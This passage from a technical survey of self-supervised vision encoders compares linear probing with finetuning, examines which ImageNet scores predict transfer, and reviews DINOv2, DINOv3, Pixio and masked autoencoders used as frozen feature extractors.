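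A medical example is closer to the original finding. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of UNI, a network pretrained on microscope images of tissue. The finetuned and frozen versions scored about the same on local patients, but a linear probe on the frozen features did better than the finetuned network on patients from an outside collection. The review treats such failures as a possible but not inevitable result of full finetuning.

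The broadest evidence, however, shows that finetuned models can be robust. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers, including the share of accuracy that survives a change of visual style. With a linear probe, self-supervised models did worse than supervised models on most of these qualities, but not on the style measure. After full finetuning, they did better than supervised models on most qualities. But this comparison is with supervised models, and many of the self-supervised ones had seen more images. It doesn't tell us whether finetuning made any particular model less robust.

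Training length can distort these comparisons too. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, finetuned a small MAE on ImageNet-100 and compared it with new networks that had learned to copy its attention maps. When training stopped once accuracy on familiar images levelled off, the copies kept a smaller share of their accuracy on shifted images than the finetuned MAE did. When Ponnock let them finish their full schedules, the difference fell below the preset threshold of 0.01 in two of three random seeds. Kumar and colleagues also used familiar data to choose their stopping points. When they used shifted data instead, the probe still beat finetuning by 67.1% to 61.3%, but they didn't extend training beyond the planned number of epochs.

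## A 26-model test of which score predicts transfer

Marks and colleagues tested which ImageNet score best predicts how well a pretrained model will do on other images. They scored 26 self-supervised models (17 ResNet-50s and nine ViT-Bs) on ImageNet in five ways: linear probing, nearest-neighbour probing, and finetuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. Then they probed and finetuned the same models on eleven other datasets. These include common objects (Pascal VOC and Caltech-256), bird species, wildlife from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-D, which shows ImageNet classes in six styles such as sketches and clip art.

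They compared scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. If two scores agree on three models except for swapping the first two, $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$.

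### Probes as predictors

The linear probe on ImageNet best predicted how the models ranked on other datasets, with a correlation of 0.85 averaged over datasets and scoring methods. Nearest neighbours came next with 0.84. The two are almost the same measure, since their rankings of the models on ImageNet correlate at 0.99 when the features are normalised.

That average favours the probes because some of the results being predicted were themselves probe scores. On datasets with new categories, nearest-neighbour accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, but only 0.62 with full finetuning accuracy on ImageNet. A score measured on frozen features is therefore the better guide for someone who plans to use frozen features. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (Gwilliam and Shrivastava, 2022) provides a small independent check with six ResNet-50s. The models'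 nearest-neighbour scores on ImageNet had rank correlations of 0.83, 0.71 and 0.89 with their scores on aircraft, flowers and North American birds, respectively.

More surprisingly, full finetuning on ImageNet predicted finetuned performance on the other datasets less well than both kinds of probe and finetuning on few labels, though it should be the natural predictor. Its correlation was only 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles. Marks and colleagues recommend finetuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels to predict finetuned transfer. They suggest that this works well because most of their other datasets are small, so finetuning on them takes about as few training steps as finetuning on a fraction of ImageNet.

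### What happens within one backbone

The 26 models include both ResNets and ViTs, which matters a lot for this test. Marks and colleagues published scores for each model, so the test can be repeated for each architecture separately. The table shows how well the linear probe and full finetuning scores on ImageNet predict the models' ranking after finetuning on four other datasets.

| Finetuned on | All 26: probe | All 26: finetuning | ResNets: probe | ResNets: finetuning | ViTs: probe | ViTs: finetuning |
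|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Bird species | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-D sketches | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| iNaturalist species | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Across all 26 models, the probe score predicts transfer better than the finetuning score on three of the four datasets, but among ResNets alone or ViTs alone, finetuning is at least as good on all four. This suggests that the low correlations of full finetuning come mostly from comparing ResNets with ViTs. It doesn't show that finetuning is the better predictor, because most of the differences are small, and with nine ViTs, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking changes the correlation by 0.02.

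ViTs take the top eight places after full finetuning on ImageNet, but several of them finetune badly on small datasets. On bird species, finetuned MoCo v3 reaches 76.2% with a ResNet but 59.0% with a ViT. A linear probe on the same frozen ViT gets 71.8%, so the 59.0% looks like a failure of the finetuning recipe. The gap is larger for SimSiam's ResNet, which gets 83.0% on Pascal VOC with a linear probe and 54.8% after finetuning.

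Marks and colleagues normalised the features before the probe's classifier but not before the finetuned one, a difference that matters most when training is short. Finetuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels can also suffer from missing normalisation, which may be part of why its score predicts finetuned transfer so well. On bird species, that score has a correlation of 0.78 with the finetuned results. Adding normalisation to the 10% finetuning lowers the correlation to 0.70, about the same as the linear probe's.

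Rank correlation also counts a lead of 0.1 points as much as a lead of 10. Six of the ResNets finetune to between 75.6% and 76.5% on ImageNet, and their order could easily change with another random seed. Marks and colleagues repeated runs with three seeds, but only for one model per protocol and dataset. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) raises the same worry about the whole field, since most new methods improve on their predecessors by about one point on ImageNet, which could be chance.

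### Does the backbone explain the probe gap?

Marks and colleagues also challenge the usual explanation of the probe gap, that masked pretraining causes it. Masked models do have wider gaps in their data, but those models are usually ViTs, while many of the older joint-embedding models are ResNets. When the researchers fitted a line to finetuned accuracy against probe accuracy, every ViT lay above it. DINO and MoCo v3 were below the line with a ResNet and above it with a ViT. Marks and colleagues concluded that the backbone causes the difference, not the pretraining family.

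Comparing only ViT-Bs tests this directly, because if the backbone explained the gaps, they should be similar across these models. The table gives their ImageNet scores, with normalised features for the probe. PixMIM is a pixel-predicting method related to MAE, and MILAN and EVA are masked methods guided by models trained on images with text.

| Model | Backbone | Linear probe (%) | Finetuned (%) | Probe gap (points) |
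|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 2.7 |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 2.8 |
| iBOT | ViT-B | 78.9 | 82.5 | 3.6 |
| DINO | ViT-B | 77.6 | 81.3 | 3.7 |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-B | 76.3 | 80.8 | 4.5 |
| MILAN | ViT-B | 78.8 | 84.4 | 5.6 |
| BEiT v2 | ViT-B | 78.2 | 84.8 | 6.6 |
| MAE | ViT-B | 66.7 | 79.3 | 12.6 |
| PixMIM | ViT-B | 66.5 | 79.2 | 12.7 |
| EVA | ViT-B | 68.7 | 82.1 | 13.4 |
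| MaskFeat | ViT-B | 51.7 | 76.4 | 24.7 |

Changing the backbone widens the gap between the linear probing and finetuning scores by 1.0 points for DINO and 1.7 for MoCo v3, while changing the method from DINO to MAE on the same backbone widens it by 8.9. I think the choice of backbone doesn't explain the gap, or at least not its size.

The regression line doesn't support the explanation, because it already allows for wide gaps between the two scores. Fitted to the 26 published pairs of scores, it has a slope of about 0.22, so a model that scores 10 points lower with a probe should score only about 2 points lower after finetuning. MAE is 2.3 points above the line and DINO's ViT is 1.9, so they look alike by this measure, although MAE's probe score is 10.9 points lower. The line does show that ViTs finetune better than ResNets with the same probe score, but not why MAE's probe score is so low.

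Wide gaps also occur in models other than ViTs. The gap is 39.7 points for the ResNet-50 pretrained with jigsaw puzzles, 31.4 for the one pretrained with rotation prediction, and 20.7 for Wu and colleagues' forerunner of contrastive learning.

The families still differ, but "masked" is too broad a label. Marks and colleagues count iBOT as generative, yet its gap is as narrow as DINO's, and the gaps of MILAN and BEiT v2 are only slightly wider. The models with wide gaps are those that predict pixels or edges, plus EVA, which is an exception because it too had help from a model trained with text. The comparison includes only two purely joint-embedding ViTs, so it shows little about how that family varies.

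In the finetuned column, MAE scores lower than DINO and MoCo v3, whereas its inventors reported a higher score than either. Finetuned accuracy is lower than originally published by 4.3 points for MAE, 2.4 for MoCo v3 and 1.5 for DINO. Marks and colleagues used one typical recipe for all models so that the scores would be comparable, and they expected some to differ from the published ones. But all three scores are also below the 82.3% that He and colleagues got when starting from random weights, so the recipe was probably too weak to show what finetuning can do, and it seems to have lowered MAE's score the most. Under this recipe, the probed and finetuned rankings of the nine ViTs agree well, with a correlation of 0.88.

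### The number of labels

The number of labelled images in the new task strongly affects which family transfers better after finetuning. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* shows this with ViT-Tiny, which has 5.7 million weights. The researchers pretrained it on ImageNet for 400 epochs with either MAE or MoCo v3, then finetuned it on datasets of different sizes.

| Dataset | Training images | From scratch (%) | MoCo v3 (%) | MAE (%) | MAE's lead (points) |
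|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,000 | 30.2 | 94.8 | 85.8 | −9.0 |
| Pets | 4,000 | 26.1 | 87.8 | 76.5 | −11.3 |
| Aircraft | 7,000 | 9.4 | 73.7 | 64.6 | −9.1 |
| Cars | 8,000 | 6.8 | 83.9 | 78.8 | −5.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 42.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | −5.0 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 438,000 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 60.6 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | 1,280,000 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 1.2 |

MoCo v3 does better on the five small datasets and MAE on the two large ones. On iNaturalist, MoCo v3 does worse than training from scratch. The total number of images seems to matter more than the number per class, because MoCo v3 does better on CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, while MAE does better on iNaturalist, which has only about 54. The datasets also differ in how closely they resemble ImageNet, so size may not be the whole explanation. But when Alkin and colleagues varied only the number of ImageNet labels,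 MAE also needed many labels to catch up with iBOT.

The ViT-B scores from Marks and colleagues show the same trend without the reversal. With 1% of the ImageNet labels and normalised features, DINO leads MAE by 15.0 points after finetuning. Its lead falls to 6.9 points with 10% of the labels and to 2.0 with all of them.

The ViT-Tiny researchers traced the effect to the later layers. They kept the first few pretrained blocks, reset the rest to random weights and finetuned the network on ImageNet. Keeping a few early blocks preserved most of the benefit of pretraining with either MoCo v3 or MAE. On small datasets, the later blocks mattered too. MoCo v3's later layers resemble those of a network trained on labels and MAE's don't, so a model pretrained with MAE has more to learn during finetuning, and a few thousand images aren't enough for that.

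Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers*, extended the study to DINO and four more masked methods, including BEiT and SimMIM. Masked pretraining again generally did better on ImageNet and much worse on small datasets. They also used distillation from a teacher network during MAE pretraining to improve the later layers, which raised accuracy on both the small datasets and ImageNet. This supports their explanation, although knowledge from the teacher may also have contributed to the gains.

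Another of the ViT-Tiny experiments makes the finetuned ImageNet score look less informative. MAE pretraining on only 1% of the ImageNet images, with the same number of training steps, still led to 77.9% accuracy after finetuning, against 78.0% with all of them. MAE can therefore learn what it contributes to that score from about 13,000 images. The researchers suggest that this contribution is mainly a tendency to attend to nearby patches.

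### Why earlier studies reached other conclusions

Newell and Deng found no correlation between probing and finetuning scores, and the VTAB study called probing a poor proxy. Marks and colleagues found that probing predicts transfer well, even with finetuning. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Marks and colleagues tested 26 models, with probe scores from 32.5% for jigsaw puzzles to 78.9% for iBOT, and almost any sensible score will rank iBOT above jigsaw. Newell and Deng compared four methods, where one or two reversals in rank are enough to remove a correlation.

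The studies also had different aims. Gwilliam and Shrivastava left out full finetuning because they wanted to evaluate the features rather than the network as an initialisation. The ViT-Tiny researchers made finetuning their default because they cared about practical usefulness.

The main limitation of the 26-model test is that it covers only classification. Marks and colleagues left out detection, segmentation and depth estimation because of the cost. In a study that predates MAE, Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020) found that ImageNet accuracy correlates strongly with transfer to recognition tasks with many labels, less with few-label recognition, and less still with detection and dense prediction (tasks that need an output for every part of the image). *Battle of the Backbones* includes detection among its more than 1,500 training runs, but it compares pretrained models to find the best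 one and doesn't test which score best predicts transfer.

The detection results for masked models suggest that the probe is the worse predictor of transfer. In the ConMIM researchers' rerun on COCO, four ViT-Bs rank in the same order as they do by finetuned ImageNet accuracy, apart from a tie for last place on ImageNet. The probe ranks MoCo v3 first, though it is the worst of the four at detection, and puts SimMIM, the best at detection, joint last. Four models are too few to settle which score predicts better, and the differences in detection are small. On ViT-Tiny the difference nearly vanishes, with MAE reaching an average precision of 39.9 and MoCo v3 39.7, compared with 32.7 from scratch and 40.4 after pretraining with labels.

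## DINOv2, DINOv3 and large masked models used frozen

Most of the models compared so far learned from the 1.28 million ImageNet-1K images and have fewer than 650 million weights. Meta built DINOv2 and DINOv3 at a larger scale and designed them to work without finetuning. DINOv2 has up to 1.1 billion weights and learned from 142 million images. DINOv3 has up to 6.7 billion weights and learned from about 1.7 billion images. Meta researchers have also trained masked autoencoders with billions of weights on two billion web images.

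On ImageNet, linear probing now scores almost as high as finetuning for the DINO models, but not for the masked autoencoders. On depth estimation with frozen features, however, a large masked autoencoder matches or beats DINOv3.

### One loss for the image and one for its patches

Like the original DINO, both models train a student network to match a slowly updated teacher. *DINOv2* (2023) combines two losses. For the first, the student and the teacher receive different crops of an image. A small network (the head) turns each class token into scores for a large set of learned prototypes, which work a bit like classes without names. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher, and the loss is

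$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s.$$

The second loss comes from iBOT. It hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to predict the teacher's prototype probabilities at each hidden position $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_i p_{ti} \log p_{si}.$$

DINOv2 is therefore both a joint-embedding method and a form of masked image modelling that predicts features instead of pixels. The masked loss mostly helps the patch tokens. Adding it raised ImageNet probe accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%, but raised linear segmentation on ADE20K from 44.2 to 47.1 mIoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes).

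A third term, KoLeo, pushes each image's features away from their nearest neighbour in the batch. It raised the score for retrieving matching landmark photographs from 55.6 to 63.9 and changed segmentation results very little.

### Protecting the patches during long training

DINOv3 starts from nearly the same losses as DINOv2. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found that when large models were trained for a long time, the ImageNet probe score kept rising throughout training, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 iterations. The largest model's segmentation score ended below its early level. The patch tokens had become more similar to the class token and so less specific to their own location.

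*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in Web-DINO, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DINOv2's method on web images. Going from 2 to 8 billion training examples raised the ImageNet probe from 86.0% to 86.5% but made the patch features worse. Linear segmentation on ADE20K fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and the error of a linear depth probe on indoor scenes (NYUv2) rose by 29%, from 0.380 to 0.491. With a probe that reads four layers, the depth error rose by only 11%, so the earlier layers seem to have kept some of the detail.

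DINOv3's remedy is Gram anchoring. Scale each patch token to length 1 and stack the tokens of an image into a matrix, $X_S$ for the student and $X_G$ for an earlier checkpoint with good patch features. The products $X X^\top$ then hold the similarities between all pairs of patches, and the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of similarities.

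Suppose two patches have perpendicular features of length 1, so their similarity is 0. If training adds to both features a third vector of length 1, perpendicular to each, their similarity rises to 1/2. The loss is then $2 \times (1/2)^2 = 1/2$, because each pair appears twice in the matrix. Rotating all the features together would add nothing to the loss, so the student can still change its features as long as it preserves the similarities between patches.

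Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million iterations, and segmentation and depth improved within the next 10,000. The best version runs the earlier checkpoint on images at twice the usual resolution. It raised ADE20K segmentation from 50.3 to 55.7 and reduced NYUv2 depth error from 0.307 to 0.281. ImageNet probe accuracy fell by 0.2 points, so improving the patch features barely reduced class separability.

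Gram anchoring doesn't protect every kind of local information equally. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant that uses a DINO checkpoint as the reference. On ViT-B, the variant made patches much easier to match across views but had mixed effects on how well a probe could recover a patch's appearance. On ViT-L, it improved appearance recovery in the deep layers but didn't consistently improve matching.

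### What remains of the gap on ImageNet

Siméoni and colleagues compared large frozen encoders using only linear readouts. PEcore and SigLIP 2 learned from images with captions.

| Frozen encoder | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 38.9 | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 0.309 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 49.5 | 0.372 |
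| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 42.7 | 0.466 |

DINOv3's linear probe scores 88.4%, above the 86.9% that He and colleagues got by finetuning their largest masked autoencoder. Finetuning could plausibly add a few points to DINOv3, but not the 10.3 points it added to that autoencoder. A gain that large would bring DINOv3 to 98.7%, while the best result in the DINOv3 paper's wider comparison is 89.5%, from a probe on a supervised ViT with 22 billion weights.

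The gap between the probe and finetuning scores is small partly because ImageNet accuracy is close to its ceiling. DINOv3 also trained on ImageNet's images, without labels, in 10% of its batches. This probably helped its probe score, though perhaps not by much. In a DINOv2 experiment, removing the ImageNet-1K classes from the ImageNet-22K pretraining set lowered the probe score only from 85.9% to 85.3%.

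The readout can matter even for these models. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, DINOv3's ViT-B scores 76.8% with a linear probe and 83.4% with an attentive one, a difference almost as large as MAE's. But that linear score looks too low. The same table lists iBOT's ViT-B at 72.9%, about 6 points less than other groups found. Siméoni and colleagues report 89.3% for DINOv3's ViT-B on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the validation set. *CanViT* (2026) retrained linear probes for the five smaller DINOv3 ViTs, and all of them matched or exceeded the reported ReaL scores.

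Medical segmentation provides clearer evidence that a linear readout can miss information in frozen features. *DINO-MVR* (2026) outlines polyps in endoscopy images using a frozen DINOv3 ViT-B. Of the readout changes it tested, replacing the small nonlinear classifier with a linear one reduced performance the most.

### Frozen encoders against finetuned systems

Siméoni and colleagues also built complete systems on top of the frozen 7-billion-weight model. For object detection, they trained a detector with 100 million weights and reached an average precision of 66.1 on COCO, against 66.0 for the best finetuned competitor. Their lead was larger on COCO-O, which has the same classes in unusual styles and conditions, at 66.4 to 64.0. On ADE20K segmentation, they tied with the best finetuned system at 63.0 mIoU. Their depth estimator beat a finetuned version of Depth Anything V2, a leading system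 built on DINOv2, on the datasets where both had scores.

These results show that a frozen encoder can support top scores on spatial tasks. They leave open whether finetuning DINOv3 would improve the scores further, because the competitors use other encoders, most of them much smaller. The trained parts can also be large. The segmentation decoder has 927 million weights, more than ten times as many as a whole ViT-B.

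Finetuning the DINOv2 encoder worked better than freezing it in *Déjà View* (2026), which reconstructs 3D scenes from several photographs. On a camera-pose score that counts only errors below 3 degrees, the system reached 24.5 with the encoder frozen and 33.3 with it finetuned at a tenth of the base learning rate. Finetuning helped less when the tolerance was 30 degrees, with scores of 82.8 frozen and 86.9 finetuned.

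### Masked autoencoders on two billion images

Fan and colleagues trained masked autoencoders with 1 to 5 billion weights on the same two billion web images as Web-DINO. They attached each frozen encoder to a language model, trained the language model and a small connecting network, and tested the combination on questions about images. At 5 billion weights, the masked autoencoder averaged 51.5 and Web-DINO 52.8. The masked autoencoder was better at reading charts and text (32.7 to 30.2) and worse in the other categories. Pixel reconstruction therefore scales reasonably well, but these scores are weak evidence about linear separability because an 8-billion-weight language model is a very powerful readout.

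Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the method as well as the scale in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. Their model, Pixio, has 5.4 billion weights and still predicts only pixels. It has a deeper decoder than MAE, hides patches in blocks instead of one at a time, and uses several class tokens. They tested these changes on a ViT-H, with about 5 billion training examples in every run. Each of the first four rows in the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

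| Version | Pretraining images | ImageNet, nearest neighbours (%) | NYUv2 depth error | ADE20K (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAE | ImageNet-21K | 35.3 | 0.431 | 35.8 |
| 32 decoder blocks instead of 8 | ImageNet-21K | 55.8 | 0.410 | 40.4 |
| Masks of 2×2 patches | ImageNet-21K | 63.3 | 0.358 | 44.5 |
| Four class tokens | ImageNet-21K | 75.1 | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| Plain MAE | 2 billion web images | 37.9 | 0.392 | 37.2 |
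| All three changes | 2 billion web images | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 |

Replacing the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K with two billion more varied web images raised plain MAE's nearest-neighbour accuracy by only 2.6 points, while the three design changes raised it by 39.8 points on the smaller dataset. Results with the deeper decoder also support He and colleagues' explanation that, with a shallower decoder, the encoder's last blocks help with reconstruction. In their original ViT-H, the best block's nearest-neighbour accuracy was 7.1 points higher than the last block's, compared with a difference of 2.4 points in Pixio.

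The next table compares the 631-million-parameter version of Pixio, trained to reproduce the full model's features, with other frozen encoders. DPT is a trained decoder that combines features from four blocks.

| Frozen encoder | Weights (millions) | NYUv2 error, DPT | NYUv2 error, linear | ADE20K, DPT | ADE20K, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-H | 631 | 0.465 | 0.595 | 37.6 | 35.2 |
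| DINOv2, ViT-g | 1,137 | 0.355 | 0.560 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| DINOv3, ViT-H+ | 841 | 0.320 | 0.559 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| Pixio, ViT-H | 631 | 0.268 | 0.366 | 53.6 | 50.2 |

With DPT, Pixio's depth error is 16% lower than DINOv3's, and the two are about level on segmentation. Most of Pixio's very large lead on depth with a linear readout probably comes from the protocol. Siméoni and colleagues report a linear depth error of 0.352 for the same DINOv3 network, slightly better than Pixio's 0.366. Yang and colleagues' linear layer predicts depth directly as a number. Other depth probes score a set of possible depths and average them, which makes the readout more flexible. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026), for example, uses 256 depth bins. Image resolution may also have differed. The DPT comparison is therefore better evidence for Pixio's advantage.

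Pixio is much weaker at classification. Its largest version scores 68.4% on ImageNet with nearest neighbours, compared with 84.6% for DINOv3 after a shortened training run. Yang and colleagues note that DINOv3's training data included ImageNet images, while Pixio's didn't deliberately include any. The training images do affect Pixio's method, which reached 77.2% when pretrained on ImageNet-1K alone. But when Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 on raw web images, it still scored 80.1%, nearly 12 points above Pixio, so the choice of images explains only part of the difference.

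Pixio also trails DINOv3 with a linear probe, so scale and a better design haven't removed the probe gap for pixel reconstruction. The gap shrinks substantially once the last encoder block is trainable. He et al. saw a similar pattern with MAE and MoCo v3 on ImageNet-1K.

### Why class labels and depth reward different features

Invariance that helps a class probe can hurt a depth probe. A dog has the same ImageNet label at one metre from the camera as at five, but a depth probe relies on the information that changes with distance.

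The results above fit this explanation. PEcore has the highest ImageNet score in the linear comparison and the lowest scores on segmentation and depth. Going from one class token to four raised Pixio's classification accuracy by 11.8 points without improving depth estimation, presumably because the extra tokens collect whole-image information that depth estimation doesn't use. Switching Pixio's training data from ImageNet-21K to web images then lowered its classification accuracy by 15.6 points and improved depth estimation.

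The two goals do not always conflict. DINOv3 learns by matching crops and is still excellent at depth estimation, because its patch-level losses preserve information that the image-level loss would otherwise remove. Segmentation involves both naming objects and locating their edges, so it needs both kinds of information, which may be why Pixio and DINOv3 score nearly the same on it.

Depth scores, like ImageNet scores, are closer together after finetuning. With frozen encoders and DPT, the share of NYUv2 pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth was 80.8% for MAE, 93.2% for DINOv3 and 95.5% for Pixio. When Yang and colleagues trained the encoders too, the shares were 97.0%, 98.2% and 98.0%. The second test used different training images and ignored the overall scale of the scene, which makes it easier, so only some of the convergence comes from finetuning.

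### When freezing pays

Freezing the encoder has the most practical benefit when several tasks share it. One pass through the network produces features for all of them, and each new task needs only a small readout. Separately finetuned networks would require a copy of the weights and a pass over each image for every task. Training with a frozen encoder also takes less compute, because researchers can compute the features once and save them, as *CanViT* does for its probes.

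The computation saved by sharing frozen features across tasks depends on the size of the encoder. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, DINOv3's largest model needs about 3,550 billion operations, roughly 22 times the 163 billion its ViT-L needs. If a finetuned ViT-L is accurate enough, running a separate one for each task takes less computation than sharing the largest model's frozen features, until there are about 22 tasks. The smaller DINOv3 models, which learned from the largest one, ease this tradeoff between accuracy and computation. Siméoni and colleagues found that their ViT-H+ performs about as well as the largest model with an eighth of the weights.

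Finetuning is more attractive for a single task with plenty of labels, especially one that needs precise geometry, as *Déjà View* shows. A better readout of frozen features may not be enough in such cases. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* read features from a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S at a finer resolution than its patches, but this lowered the depth error by only about 1%.

### The leading frozen encoders in late 2026

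No frozen encoder is best on every task. In Siméoni and colleagues' comparison of large encoders, PEcore and SigLIP 2, which were trained on captioned images, beat DINOv3 by less than a point on ImageNet, but DINOv3 beat them by a wide margin on segmentation and depth estimation. Yang and colleagues found that Pixio estimates depth better than DINOv3 at similar model sizes, but DINOv3 is still the usual choice.

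Researchers kept choosing DINOv3 throughout 2026. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) found that DINOv3 worked better than SigLIP 2 as the frozen encoder of an image generator at both sizes tested. *FROST* (2026), which segments objects from a few examples without training, got its best results from DINOv3's ViT-L rather than from the 7-billion-parameter model. The general version of DINOv3 also beat the version pretrained on satellite images by 14.3 points.

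*CrevasseSeg* (2026), by contrast, found the frozen satellite version of DINOv3 to be a strong baseline for glacier crevasses in drone images. Replacing it with a masked autoencoder pretrained on aerial and satellite images lowered the score to 48.4, close to what a model would score by always making the same prediction. The two encoders differ in training data as well as method, so reconstruction may not be the only cause.

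Models trained to reconstruct 3D scenes now match points between photographs better than DINOv3, but only with a trained readout. *RoMa-Ω* (2026) compared frozen features from several such models with DINOv3's. With nearest-neighbour matching, DINOv3 did well and the later layers of the 3D models did badly. With a learned linear projection and a small decoder, those layers consistently beat DINOv3, and VGGT-Ω was the best of the 3D models.
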